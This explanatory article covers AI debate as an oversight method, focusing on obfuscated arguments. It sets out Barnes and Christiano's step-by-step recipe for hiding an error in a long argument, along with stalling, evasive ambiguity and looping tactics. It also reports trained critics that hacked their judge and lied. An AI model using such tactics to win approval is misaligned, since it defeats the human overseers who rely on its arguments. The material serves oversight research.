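# Obfuscated arguments in AI debate, and whether training leads debaters to use them

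## What is AI debate, and what separates a prompted debater from a trained one?

AI debate is a proposed way to train AI systems on questions whose answers a human supervisor cannot check unaided. Two AI models argue about a question in front of a judge, who is either a person or a weaker model, and the judge's verdict rewards one debater and penalizes the other. Proponents hope that honest answers will win. Irving, Christiano and Amodei set out the idea at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Debate is now one of the main proposals in scalable oversight, the branch of AI safety research on how to supervise systems whose work people can no longer assess directly.

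Training on human judgement works well when a person can do the task or recognise a good result. If the person can do the task, a model can learn by imitation. If the person can only recognise a good result, they can rate the model's attempts. Irving and colleagues give the example of a robot doing a backflip, which is hard to demonstrate through the robot's controls but easy to recognise. On harder tasks, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to notice. A second model could point out flaws, but the person may be unable to tell a real flaw from an invented one, so the criticism needs its own critic, and so on. Debate turns this regress into a game in which two models answer each other until they reach something the person can decide.

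### How the game works

Both debaters receive the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks the debater who made the most useful true statement. The game is zero-sum, so anything that raises one debater's chance of winning lowers the other's by the same amount.

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the question of where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would side with Bob. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one debater sees nothing more to say that could change the judge's mind, and resigns. Ending it as soon as the judge felt sure could cut it short, because this judge might have felt sure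 of Bali after Bob's first statement and then of Alaska after Alice's reply.

This debate leaves out most of the relevant considerations, such as beaches, temperatures and prices. If Alice had answered Bob with "no, wait, Hawaii", she would have lost, because she would have abandoned Alaska. All the possible points and counterpoints form a tree too large to show to anyone, and a debate follows a single path down it. The path is still informative because each debater steers towards the point where the opponent's case looks weakest. Irving and colleagues compare debate to the board game Go, in which an amateur cannot evaluate an expert's opening move but can watch two experts play the game out and count the score.

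This narrowing is called recursion. The debate moves from a claim to one of the subclaims that support it, then to something that supports that subclaim, until the judge can check a claim directly. This requires a debater who knows which subclaim to dispute. *AI safety via debate* (2018), OpenAI's plain-language post on the same proposal, describes recursion as focusing on simpler and simpler factual disputes. For a harder case than holidays, Irving and colleagues imagine a proof of several thousand pages in a field the judge has never studied. Alice says that the first mistake is a particular lemma on page 1729. Bob says that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem. They go on until they disagree about one small logical step, which the judge may be able to check without understanding every word in it.

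Debate depends on the central claim of Irving and colleagues that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They treat this as an empirical question whose answer could vary by setting. If the claim holds, telling the truth is a debater's best strategy for winning. They also stress that neither debater has to lie, because each chooses its own answer and both may choose the same one. Experimenters often assign one debater the correct answer and the other a wrong one instead, so that they can count how often the first (the honest debater) beats the second (the dishonest debater).

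Many recent experiments instead use unequal roles, in which a proposer offers an answer and a critic attacks it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) had a Google DeepMind model play both roles on mathematics problems. They sampled a weaker judge model eight times per debate, then rewarded the proposer with the fraction *r* of votes in its favour and the critic with 1 − *r*. The critic gains whenever the judge rejects a solution, even a correct one, so the principle that nobody has to lie no longer applies to both players. Two members of the team, Brown-Cohen and Kenton, accept this in a blog post of the same title about the same work. They compare the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney and say that it may lie, because the proposer's first answer is the only part of the debate they intend to use.

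To test whether an opponent helps, researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues to the judge unopposed. The speaker in *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes a version in which the consultant is equally likely to argue for the right or the wrong answer, so a judge who guesses scores 50 percent. The speaker calls this setup a stand-in for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common practice of training a model on people's ratings of its answers.

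Judge hacking means winning by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right, and a model can do it with or without an opponent. Brown-Cohen and Kenton found a crude form of it in their critic, which used bold type and capital letters and insisted that the solution contained a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw.

### Prompting, selecting and training

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method in which a model improves through self-play, by debating a copy of itself. Self-play had already produced superhuman Go programs. In self-play, a beginner faces a beginner, and as one side gets better, the other has to improve to keep up. After training, the model can answer a user's question without a debate. OpenAI's post cautioned that no theory guarantees that self-play will arrive at optimal play or correct statements, and that caution still applies.

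Language models in 2018 were too weak to try this in ordinary language, Quanta Magazine recounts, so the paper relied on conceptual arguments and a toy experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small image classifier that saw only six pixels of each digit. Two players, one honest and one lying, took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. With random pixels, the classifier was right 59.4 percent of the time. When the pixels came from a debate in which both players had to declare their digit in advance, the honest player won 88.9 percent of the time. Neither player was trained. A search program chose each move by trying thousands of continuations against the fixed judge.

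Language models later became good enough to argue on request, and most experimenters prompted them to do so. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that published a study of debate in 2026, notes that existing experiments mostly test whether a debate helps a judge reach better verdicts, and that few use the verdicts to train models. In one early exception, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters on two-option questions about long texts. But for years "AI debate" usually meant an inference-only experiment, which samples outputs from models without changing the models.

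The difference between prompted and trained debaters matters because a language model's habits are stored in its weights, the very large set of numbers that a neural network's behaviour depends on. A prompt is text that the model reads before it writes. Prompts can change the output a great deal, but they don't change the weights, so a model that loses a debate enters the next one unchanged. A prompted debater has already been through a lot of training, but none of it was aimed at winning debates.

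Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights. The model makes many attempts, each receives a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make attempts like the better-rewarded ones more likely. Over many steps, this can make a rare behaviour routine. In debate, the reward is the judge's verdict, and the algorithm has no information about how the debater earned it.

Kenton and colleagues found that training can lead a critic to behave differently from how it was prompted. They told some critics to confirm correct solutions and criticise only material flaws, and told others to present the strongest case against the proposer. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did so late in training, by which point critics under both prompts had the same adversarial, nitpicking style. An experimenter who tested the model only before training, with the first prompt, would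 have seen a fairly cooperative critic.

Best-of-N sits between prompting and training. The experimenter samples N outputs from a model, has the judge score each one, and keeps the highest-scoring output. The weights stay fixed, but selecting for the judge's preferences applies some of the same pressure as training. Arcadia Alignment uses the method as a low-compute stand-in for a training run. In its experiments, selection among proposals changed the proposer's win rate by more than 20 percentage points. In some settings, selection alone produced judge hacking, with the win rate rising while the accuracy of the chosen answers fell.

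Arcadia Alignment lists several limits of using best-of-N selection as a stand-in for reinforcement learning. Selection starts afresh with every question, so it cannot show a debater reusing a trick from an earlier question, whereas reinforcement learning might favour a trick that fools the judge on every question. Best-of-N can also select only from what the model already writes, so the judge cannot prefer a style of argument that never appears among the N samples.

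### Obfuscated arguments

The concept of an obfuscated argument comes from debates that Barnes and Christiano ran between people. They reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. An obfuscated argument is a long argument for a false conclusion, containing an error that neither debater can find with reasonable effort. Even if both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, the honest one cannot say where the argument goes wrong. Recursion doesn't help, because the honest debater doesn't know which subclaim to attack.

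The holiday debate shows how this differs from more familiar tricks. Suppose Bali is the more expensive choice and Bob wants the judge to believe it is cheaper. He could lie about the price of the flight, but Alice would quote the airline. He could list forty weak advantages of Bali and hope that Alice runs out of time. That might work in a school debating contest, where contestants lose marks for points they leave unanswered. Irving and colleagues designed their game to prevent this by letting a debater win by showing a flaw in one of the opponent's points, however many others the opponent has made. Bob could also appeal to something the judge already believes. Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether its conclusion seems plausible rather than whether it is valid. Their suggested remedies all concern the judge, such as taking a majority vote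 of several judges or training people to judge better.

Now suppose Bob presents a budget with several hundred interlocking estimates that add up to a cheaper trip to Bali. Alice has travelled enough to know that the total is wrong, but she checks twenty lines and finds no errors. Bob does not know which line is wrong either. Alice can only tell the judge that there must be a mistake somewhere, and Bob could say the same of a long, correct budget of hers. Even a careful, unbiased judge who considers all the evidence has no good way to tell the two cases apart. Judge hacking with bold type and capitals should become harder as judges improve. An obfuscated argument works because the opponent cannot locate the flaw, and a better judge does not change that.

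*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) describes the same imbalance in terms of computation. The dishonest side has a strategy that takes little computation, while the honest side can win only by solving an intractable problem. Theorists have redesigned the rules of debate to address this, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) still describes it as a major obstacle for earlier protocols. Whether AI debaters would actually argue this way is a separate question. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which outlines how a developer might argue that a debate-trained system is safe, lists "whether obfuscated arguments actually emerge as predicted" among its key questions.

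The hypothesis is that prompted debaters rarely use obfuscated arguments, but that training could lead debaters to use them, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever wins debates. It would not be surprising if prompted debaters rarely used them, since a model told to argue for an answer has no particular reason to build its case around an error that it cannot find itself. One reply to Barnes and Christiano's post suggests that machine learning models might be able to use the strategy even though people are not naturally very good at it, but a model that is able to use it would not necessarily do so without being asked.

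The second part of the hypothesis could be false even if the first is true. Obfuscated arguments are hard to construct, and training may instead teach a debater to write in capital letters if that wins just as often. Or, as Irving and colleagues hoped, being right may be the easiest way to win when the debater is free to choose its answer. Evidence for the first part is also only weak evidence for the second. The hypothesis predicts that a thousand transcripts from prompted debaters could contain no obfuscated arguments, but we would expect the same result if obfuscation posed no threat to AI debate.

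## How does an obfuscated argument defeat an honest opponent?

Barnes and Christiano give a recipe for building an obfuscated argument without knowing where its error will be:

1. Start from the assigned answer, whether or not it is true.
2. Choose a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50 percent likely to be true if the answer is wrong.
3. Make sure the subclaim would lend the answer real support if the opponent let it pass, and that it sounds like something an honest debater would say.
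4. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer.
5. Repeat, treating each part of that argument as a new claim to defend.

Suppose Bob has to defend the false claim that a trip to Bali is cheaper than one to Alaska. He says that food and lodging in Bali would save at least $600, and that saving $600 is enough to make Bali cheaper overall. Alice knows that Bali costs more, so she knows that at least one of these claims is false, but she can't tell which. She guesses and challenges the saving. Bob replies that lodging alone saves $400, and that if it does, food will make up the rest. Alice has to guess again. If the $600 saving is real, her first guess was wrong, and Bob can spend the rest of the debate defending a true claim.

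After many rounds of this, either Bob is defending a true claim or he has a collection of false claims that Alice didn't challenge, which make a false conclusion easy to support. He can do this without special knowledge, as long as he has enough relevant statements that neither he nor Alice can tell are true or false.

### One false step among a thousand

Barnes and Christiano also work through the recipe in formal logic, where one can count the errors. In this logic, P ⇒ Q means "if P, then Q" and is false only when P is true and Q is false.

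Let F be the false claim. The dishonest debater picks a statement A that both debaters think is 50 percent likely to be true, and asserts A and A ⇒ F. Together they imply F. Because F is false, A ⇒ F is true exactly when A is false. So exactly one of the two assertions is false, and the honest debater has even odds of guessing which.

The dishonest debater then splits each assertion again. To defend A, he picks another even-odds statement B and asserts B ⇒ A and (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A. To defend A ⇒ F, he picks an even-odds statement C and asserts C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) and (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F). That makes four assertions at the bottom of the tree, which are its leaves. Exactly one is false:

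| Is A true? | The statement that decides the rest | The only false leaf |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | C is true | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
| Yes | C is false | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
| No | B is true | B ⇒ A |
| No | B is false | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A |

If A, B and C are independent coin tosses as far as the debaters know, each row has probability 1/4, so each leaf has a 1/4 chance of being the false one.

The subclaim B ⇒ A meets the recipe's requirements because it is certain to be true if A is true and has even odds of being true if A is false. If the dishonest debater had used B itself to support A, he might have attached a false subclaim to a true A, giving the honest debater an extra error to find. With B ⇒ A, splitting a true claim produces two true claims and splitting a false claim produces one true and one false, so the number of errors stays at one however many times he splits.

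After k levels of splitting, the tree has 2^k leaves. If the judge checks m different leaves at random, the chance of finding the error is m/2^k. At depth 10 there are 1,024 leaves, so checking 20 finds the error about 2 percent of the time. The judge would have to check 512 for an even chance.

A recursive debate normally checks only one leaf, because it follows a single path down the tree. The honest debater has to choose the correct branch at every level. If she is guessing, she succeeds with probability 1/2^k. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) likewise states that the opponent of an obfuscated argument can do no better than random guessing. The last column of the table below instead assumes that she has enough insight to pick the right branch 90 percent of the time.

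| Depth | Leaves | Error found by checking 20 random leaves | Error found in one debate, by guessing | Error found in one debate, 90 percent right at each level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | certain | 25% | 81% |
| 5 | 32 | 62.5% | 3.1% | 59% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2.0% | 0.1% | 35% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.002% | 0.0001% | 12% |

So the honest debater can be right about most branches and still lose. At depth 10, a debater that is wrong about one branch in ten loses about two debates in three.

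These figures hold only if one bad step ruins the argument. If the argument could only be wrong when at least a tenth of its leaves were false, 20 random checks would find a false one about 88 percent of the time, however large the tree. Barnes and Christiano conclude that we may only be able to trust an argument if a random search would expose its flaws, either because the argument is small or because it would take many flaws to make it wrong. They believe that many important decisions rest on large arguments that a few flaws could make wrong.

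### RSA-2048

The other worked example comes from cryptography. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that RSA Laboratories published as a factoring challenge, and the debate is about whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater runs a primality test, which can show that a number is composite without finding its factors. To prove that the test works, she gives a lemma and argues that the lemma makes the test reliable. The dishonest debater picks some number X and says that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X.

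The honest debater knows that at least one of those statements is false, but she can't always tell which side to attack. If she could, she could keep narrowing the range until she had factored RSA-2048. Meanwhile, the dishonest debater can say that either the lemma or the step from it to the test must be wrong, though he can't tell which.

Taken literally, the opening split is easy for the honest debater. RSA-2048 is the product of two primes, one below its square root and one above, so whatever X the dishonest debater picks, she can name a half that contains a factor. But when he splits that half, she no longer knows which part contains the factor. Reaching a single candidate from there takes roughly a thousand halvings, and she has to guess at each one.

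In their work on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the general pattern as splitting an easy question into hard subclaims. RSA-2048 is a good example because a computer can quickly test whether a number of that size is prime, but finding the factors is so hard that some encryption relies on that difficulty.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular argument would cause problems in a real debate, because the two sides' cases look so different. The honest debater could explain to the judge that checking the proof of a primality test is far easier than factoring. If the proof contained a mistake, her opponent ought to have found it, so his failure to find one counts in her favour. Nobody would expect her to find a factor, so her failure to do so is not evidence against her. A judge could learn to recognise and reject arguments of this type. A commenter on the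 post also asks why the judge could not verify every step of the honest proof, which seems a fair question when the proof is short.

They think practical cases are harder, and note that some incorrect proofs have passed as correct for years. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem, for instance, was accepted for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. They also report that for every physics question they were studying in their debates between people, they built obfuscated arguments that they could not tell from honest ones.

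### The same objection fits a sound argument

The honest debater may also have to defend a long argument instead of attacking one. Her opponent can then make the same complaint, that it contains a mistake somewhere, as Bob could about Alice's correct holiday budget.

In both debates the judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who says it probably contains no error, and another who says it probably does. Every step the judge checks will be correct if the argument is honest, and almost every step will be correct if it is obfuscated. Suppose a judge starts out undecided between a sound argument of 1,024 steps and an obfuscated one of the same length with a single bad step. After checking 20 steps and finding no errors, the judge should be 50.5 percent confident that the argument is sound. After 512 clean checks, that confidence rises only to 67 percent.

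The judge needs a rule for arguments that nobody has refuted, and both simple rules fail. If the judge accepts these arguments, the dishonest debater wins with an obfuscated one. If the judge rejects them whenever the opponent insists there is an error, the honest debater loses every time the truth takes a long argument to establish. Rejecting them may be safer, because the judge accepts fewer false answers, but debate then fails on the difficult questions it was meant for.

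The two kinds of argument look alike only under certain conditions. Barnes and Christiano require the obfuscated argument to have few flawed steps and to be too large for a simple search to find them, and neither debater can know where they are. The honest argument must also be too large to search, and it must depend on so many steps that a few errors would invalidate it. Finally, the honest debater must be unable to convince the judge that her opponent would have found a flaw if there had been one. RSA-2048 fails this last condition, so it is poorly suited to hiding a flawed argument. The condition is met if the opponent would not in fact have found the flaw, if the honest debater does not know whether he would have, or if she knows it from long experience with similar problems, which she cannot pass on to the judge.

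A debater could be sure a conclusion is wrong and yet be unable to find the mistake in the argument for it. Experts are often in this position. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts can justifiably be 90 percent confident in many more answers than they could prove to a layperson, step by step and in a reasonable time, at that level of confidence. An expert relies on concepts and instincts built up over many cases, which may help a lot with judging the answer but not at all with checking line 700 of someone else's argument. The same could be true of a model that has learned to answer a question quickly by recognising patterns in its training data.

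The judge also can't reliably spot obfuscation by looking for an argument that is unrelated to how the debater reached its answer. An honest expert often has to replace the shortcut that convinced her with a longer case that a layperson can follow. Length isn't a reliable sign either, since honest arguments can also have many steps that all have to hold.

### What debate can settle in theory

The original case for debate included a result from complexity theory that seems to rule out this kind of defeat. Complexity theory classifies problems by the computing resources needed to solve or check them. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. This judge alone can solve the problems in the class P. If one model supplies an answer for the judge to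 check, the judge can handle the larger class NP, and each further round of reply and counter-reply lets it handle more problems. When the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the size of the question, debate with perfect play covers PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time.

The example of counting primes shows how debate can settle a question too large for the judge to check directly. Alice states how many primes there are among all numbers of up to n bits, and how many lie in the lower half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob says which. They repeat this on the half Bob picks until a single number remains, and the judge tests whether it is prime. For n = 100, about a hundred rounds settle a question about roughly 10^30 numbers. Alice's best strategy is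 therefore to give the correct total at the start.

As in the formal-logic example, a false claim splits in two at every level, but here Bob always knows which half is wrong. The proof gives both debaters unlimited computing power, so he can work out the correct count for any range. If his computing power were limited and he knew only that the total was wrong, he would have to guess.

Barnes and Christiano had earlier extended the result to a larger class, NEXP, by adding cross-examination, which lets a debater question a saved copy of the opponent that has not seen the later part of the debate. This prevents the opponent from changing what an earlier statement meant. The NEXP result suggested that debate could reward the correct answer whenever a person could understand each step of some argument for it, even if the whole argument was exponentially long. But this proof also assumes debaters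 with unlimited computing power.

They never expected to have such debaters, but they hoped that models would have clever internal representations of hard problems and could unpack just the parts the judge needed to see. They now call that hope overly optimistic. They conclude that if the debaters can only do polynomial-time computation, we can trust only conclusions in the class MA, short for Merlin-Arthur. Merlin writes down one proof of polynomial length, and Arthur checks it in polynomial time. Arthur can use randomness and accepts a small chance of error. For debate, this means that the whole argument has to be short enough to write out. Complexity theorists generally expect MA to be far smaller than PSPACE.

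Irving and colleagues presented their PSPACE result as an analogy and did not expect real machine learning systems to solve everything in PSPACE. The MA result is also an analogy, so it doesn't tell us how often a debate about physics or economics will contain a step that nobody can find. Barnes and Christiano admit that the restriction to MA might sound academic, but they think it caused serious problems in their experiments with people. Their conclusion also concerns the 2020 rules of debate, and later theorists have proposed protocols intended to get around it.

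More recent theory makes the judge's job look even easier. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) finds that the number of bits of a debate a judge must inspect to decide it correctly need only grow with the logarithm of the size of the question, for every problem in a complexity class closely related to PSPACE. If a circuit of s logic gates can compute the answer, the judge needs at most log(s) + 3 bits, or 23 for a circuit of about a million gates. This result doesn't bear on obfuscation, because the judge benefits from reading so little only if the honest debater knows which bits to show them.

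### Other ways for the honest debater to reply

Barnes and Christiano report that their debate rules don't solve the problem, even though they allow the honest debater to say exactly what she knows, which is that A and A ⇒ F can't both be true. Under these rules, debaters can attach probabilities to claims and make them conditional on the opponent's other answers. She can therefore say that A is 50 percent likely and that, if A is true, A ⇒ F is certainly false. This might not persuade a judge, because her conditional statement is only as believable as her claim that F is false, which is what the debate is about.

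Another proposal, from a commenter on the post, is that each debater write out a detailed argument in advance, in language the judge can understand. The honest debater could then quote a passage from her opponent's text and demand support for it. Barnes and Christiano reply that this does work and is close to how they would expect to run debate in practice. But it takes time in proportion to the length of the argument, so it only helps with arguments that the debaters can write out in full, which again limits debate to problems in MA. They also note that anyone who can check so many steps hardly needs a debate. Both sides could instead submit complete proofs, and a model trained to imitate a human checker could go through them line by line.

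Writing everything out would take a lot of effort in ordinary work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a model that submits a large change to a software project. With recursion, a second model can challenge one function, and the judge can settle a dispute about one library. Without recursion, the first model has to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer every plausible criticism beforehand.

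The honest debater could also argue that her opponent is using the kind of argument that people use to hide mistakes, instead of disputing whether it is correct. A second commenter suggests this, and the authors agree that it is the obvious next step, but they worry that the honest debater may have only an intuition to offer. Someone who has solved many physics problems may sense that her opponent's approach will get messy and that another would be cleaner, but she can't break that sense into steps for a judge who has solved none. An obfuscated argument can therefore succeed even if every expert finds it suspicious, as long as the judge doesn't.

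Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, had already raised a similar doubt. They suggest a meta-debate about whether a debater is arguing fairly as one remedy for bad behaviour, but warn that the meta-debate may be even harder to judge than the original question. It does work for RSA-2048, where the honest debater has a clear and general reason to distrust her opponent's argument. It should also work wherever such reasons exist and a layperson can follow them, but nobody has established how common that is.

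### Stalling

Kovařík and Carey also analyse a strategy that looks much like obfuscation to the judge. In their mathematical model, the world is a long list of features, such as the pixels of an image, and the answer to a question depends on some of them. Both debaters can see every feature. Each argument reveals the true value of one feature, and the judge hears at most N arguments from each side. The judge draws the correct statistical conclusion from the features revealed.

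Some questions in this model allow the dishonest debater to stall. Suppose the true answer is 1, but would be 0 if feature m were 1 and feature n were not. Each feature is very unlikely to be 1, so the judge at first ignores this possibility. In fact, both features are 1. When the dishonest debater reveals feature m, the judge's estimate drops to 0, and the honest debater has to use a turn revealing feature n to restore it. If the question contains many such pairs, she loses a turn to each. If she has 20 turns and needs 15 for her real evidence, six of these distractions leave her with too few. In a worse version, a single argument from the dishonest debater takes several turns to explain away.

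In a related class of questions in the model, the answer is "yes" only if all K features have the value 1. An honest debater who wants to prove "yes" has to reveal all K, while her opponent only has to avoid helping her. Her position is much like that of someone defending a long chain of reasoning against a sceptic who insists there must be an error somewhere but doesn't say where.

Stalling and obfuscation both exploit the fact that making trouble can take less effort than clearing it up. An honest debater who loses to stalling can answer every distraction but runs out of turns, while one who loses to obfuscation doesn't know where the flaw is. Kovařík and Carey prove that debate in their model favours the truth once each side has at least as many turns as there are relevant features. Obfuscation can't arise in that model, because the debaters see everything and never assert anything false.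 In a real debate, a few more turns might be enough to overcome stalling. But if an obfuscated argument has a million leaves, twenty more turns would let the honest debater make only twenty more guesses about which leaf is flawed.

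## What happened when people debated each other?

A small team at OpenAI identified the obfuscated argument problem through debates it ran between people in 2019 and 2020. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the early debates and the reasons for running them. Expert debaters represented very capable models, and a judge who knew little about the subject represented the human supervisor. If a company pays a physicist for answers that look good to a layperson, the physicist has little reason to get them right. The team hoped to find rules that rewarded honest answers more than dishonest ones, then train models under those rules. If they found no such rules for people, they expected models with superhuman expertise to be hard to train as well.

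One debater gave the correct answer and argued honestly, while the other defended a clearly worse answer. The team wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90 percent of the time after at most 10 minutes of reading. When debates fell short, the team worked out which trick was responsible, changed the rules to stop it, and ran more debates. Barnes later told Daniel Filan, in a 2021 interview for the AI safety podcast AXRP, that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for this and called it fiddling around.

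### Debaters, judges and questions

The debaters were the researchers themselves, a few colleagues and some paid contractors. Barnes sometimes played both sides.

The first judges came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. They rushed, so the team switched to better judges who could question the debaters. The debates still didn't work reliably, even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on one, which persuaded the team that the rules were also at fault. Later the team recruited online again, through a similar platform called Positly, and got careless verdicts. Barnes and Christiano then introduced a screening test that required judges to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong. The physics condition kept out people who might have solved the debate questions unaided.

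Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require a careful understanding of concepts but little mathematics. One puzzle is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The level stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and the bubble weighs almost nothing.

The team had also tried questions about a text that the debaters could read in full but the judge could see only through limited quotations. They chose physics partly because its concepts are unfamiliar and confusing to a lay judge, a difficulty they thought debate would have to handle. They wanted questions that attentive judges often got wrong and debaters reliably got right, with no single decisive argument for the answer. The debaters also had to understand why the answer was right. A question about slinkies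 failed this requirement because videos showed the answer but none of the debaters could find a convincing explanation for it.

Some puzzles were vague enough to support more than one answer. To keep debates from becoming arguments about wording, the team let debaters consult a "question-definer", who decided what the question meant without seeing the debate or knowing the answer.

### Four dishonest tactics

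In the earliest debates, the two sides took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text, and the dishonest debater often won by being evasive. In one debate about the icebergs, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice varied in density. Her opponent pretended not to understand and asked a question of his own. Judges lost track of which objections he had answered. Barnes told Filan that reading more carefully would not have been enough to fix this. If two physicists each accuse the other of a mistake, a listener who doesn't understand the problem can't tell which accusation to pursue.

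The team responded with a fixed structure. In each round, each debater wrote two to four claims supporting their answer, in no more than 250 characters, and then objected to parts of the other's case. Each could concede an objection or contest it. One contested objection became the subject of the next round, and whoever won the last round won the debate. The debaters wrote at the same time so that neither could be first to frame the problem in a misleading way.

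This structure had a weakness that free text did not. A dishonest debater could make several true claims that together suggested something false. The honest debater had to pick one claim to attack, but none of them was false. The team therefore added a question to every round about which answer was better, given everything the debaters had said in that round. The honest debater could then choose to debate that question and explain why the true claims didn't support the conclusion.

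Ambiguity was harder to deal with. One dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes from a melting iceberg, the berg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. If his opponent denied that the displacement increased, he could say he meant the displacement of the ice alone, which does increase once the air has gone. If she denied that the water would spill over, he could say he meant the displacement of the whole berg, including the air. An increase in that displacement would raise the water, but it doesn't increase. The honest debater could rarely clear up the ambiguity in 250 characters, and the judge couldn't punish every ambiguous statement because the honest debater made them too.

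The team's answer was cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent saved at an earlier point. The honest debater asks the copy whether "displacement" includes the air. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument she means to attack, so it can't choose the convenient meaning. If it says only the ice counts, she attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If it says the air counts too, she attacks the claim that displacement increases. If she asks several times and the answers vary, she quotes the contradiction to the judge.

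Nobody can save a copy of a person, so the researchers tried to get the same effect in other ways. In one version, a debater who was surprised by the opponent's answer could take the debate back to the point where the unclear term first appeared and continue from there. This relied on both sides acting in good faith, since a losing debater could go back again and again. In another version, debaters worked in teams, and a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the original statement answered the question. This gave debaters a reason to write clear notes about what they meant.

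The remaining tactic was looping. When a randomly chosen debater picked the next subclaim, the dishonest debater could keep returning to the same question, and the debate might never reach anything the judge could decide. Barnes told Filan that the team worried about forced draws as much as dishonest wins, because a method that keeps ending in draws is useless.

To stop this, Barnes and Christiano required debaters to give up a small part of their score to choose where the debate went next. If only one was willing, that debater chose. If both were, one of them was picked at random, and if neither was, the debate ended. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is can give up points several times to reach it, then win back more than she lost. A dishonest debater attacking a sound argument never reaches a mistake, so he doesn't win back the points he gave up.

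### Where the new rules stopped working

Payments for recursion only help a debater who knows which subclaim contains the mistake. Barnes told Filan that the payments were meant to use the debaters' knowledge of where the mistake was, so that the judge would not have to guess. An honest debater facing an obfuscated argument doesn't know where the mistake is, so she can pay to choose the next subclaim but has to guess which one to choose. Cross-examination has the same problem. It can force her opponent to commit to every detail of his argument, but she still has to find the detail that is wrong.

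The team had encountered the problem before the payments existed. Barnes and colleagues describe a debate in which Barnes argued both sides of a question about which of two pipes squirts water farther. She believed that without friction the distances had to be equal, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. For the dishonest side, she used Bernoulli's principle, which relates the pressure in a fluid to its speed. It seemed to show that one pipe had higher pressure and should therefore squirt water farther. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong, but she couldn't find the flaw.

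A judge might have sided with the perpetual motion argument because it was simpler. The team did not want to rely on that, because the judge would have had to weigh two large arguments against each other.

They also worked out a numerical version. Suppose both debaters know exactly how many items are in a large collection but can only estimate how many are in each half. The dishonest debater overstates the total and divides the excess evenly between the halves, where the uncertainty of the estimates hides it. He does the same at every later split. If he adds eight items to a collection of 1,024 batches, and a batch is the most anyone can count exactly, at least 1,016 of his batch counts can be correct. An honest debater who guesses which half to pursue at each split until one batch is left has less than a 1 percent chance of catching him.

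In August 2020 the team still thought that an honest debater should win if she understood her answer and had practised. Barnes advertised for people to try to prove this wrong in *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*. Applicants had to be good at physics, "very good at argumentation and deception", and convinced that a dishonest strategy could win. They would face trained honest debaters, whom the team hoped to hire at $30 an hour for at least five hours a week over two months or more. Judges would have five minutes for the final round. If the dishonest side kept losing, the team planned to recruit more people or offer prizes. Four months later, Barnes and Christiano published a description of the obfuscated argument problem, without a solution.

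### The physics argument trees

The main evidence in that December post is a set of diagrams of obfuscated arguments about three puzzles, which involve icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Each diagram is a tree with a question at the top and subquestions below it. Every question has an honest answer and a dishonest one, and the dishonest answers to the subquestions are meant to establish the dishonest answer above them. In one tree, the dishonest answer "It speeds up" is supposed to follow from answering yes to two subquestions.

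A tree is flawed if an answer doesn't follow from the answers below it, or if a dishonest answer is obviously worse than the honest one beside it. Barnes and Christiano report no easy way to find the flaw in their trees other than checking every node. At the early branches, they can't tell which half contains it. One commenter noticed that the honest debater's probabilities in the tree about the ball were what anyone would give if they knew only that the conclusion was false. The debater doubted every part equally, so her knowledge of physics didn't help her choose where to attack.

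Next to these trees are two unfinished trees for honest arguments. The way the rules scored probabilities helps explain why they are a problem for the honest side. The team used a logarithmic score, which penalizes overconfidence. Suppose a claim deserves a probability of 98 percent, and the dishonest debater says 99.99 percent while his opponent says 98 percent. Relative to his opponent, the dishonest debater gains about 0.02 points if the claim is true and loses about 5.3 if it is false, so he does worse on average. If the judge instead picked whoever came closer to the outcome, the dishonest debater would win 98 percent of the time.

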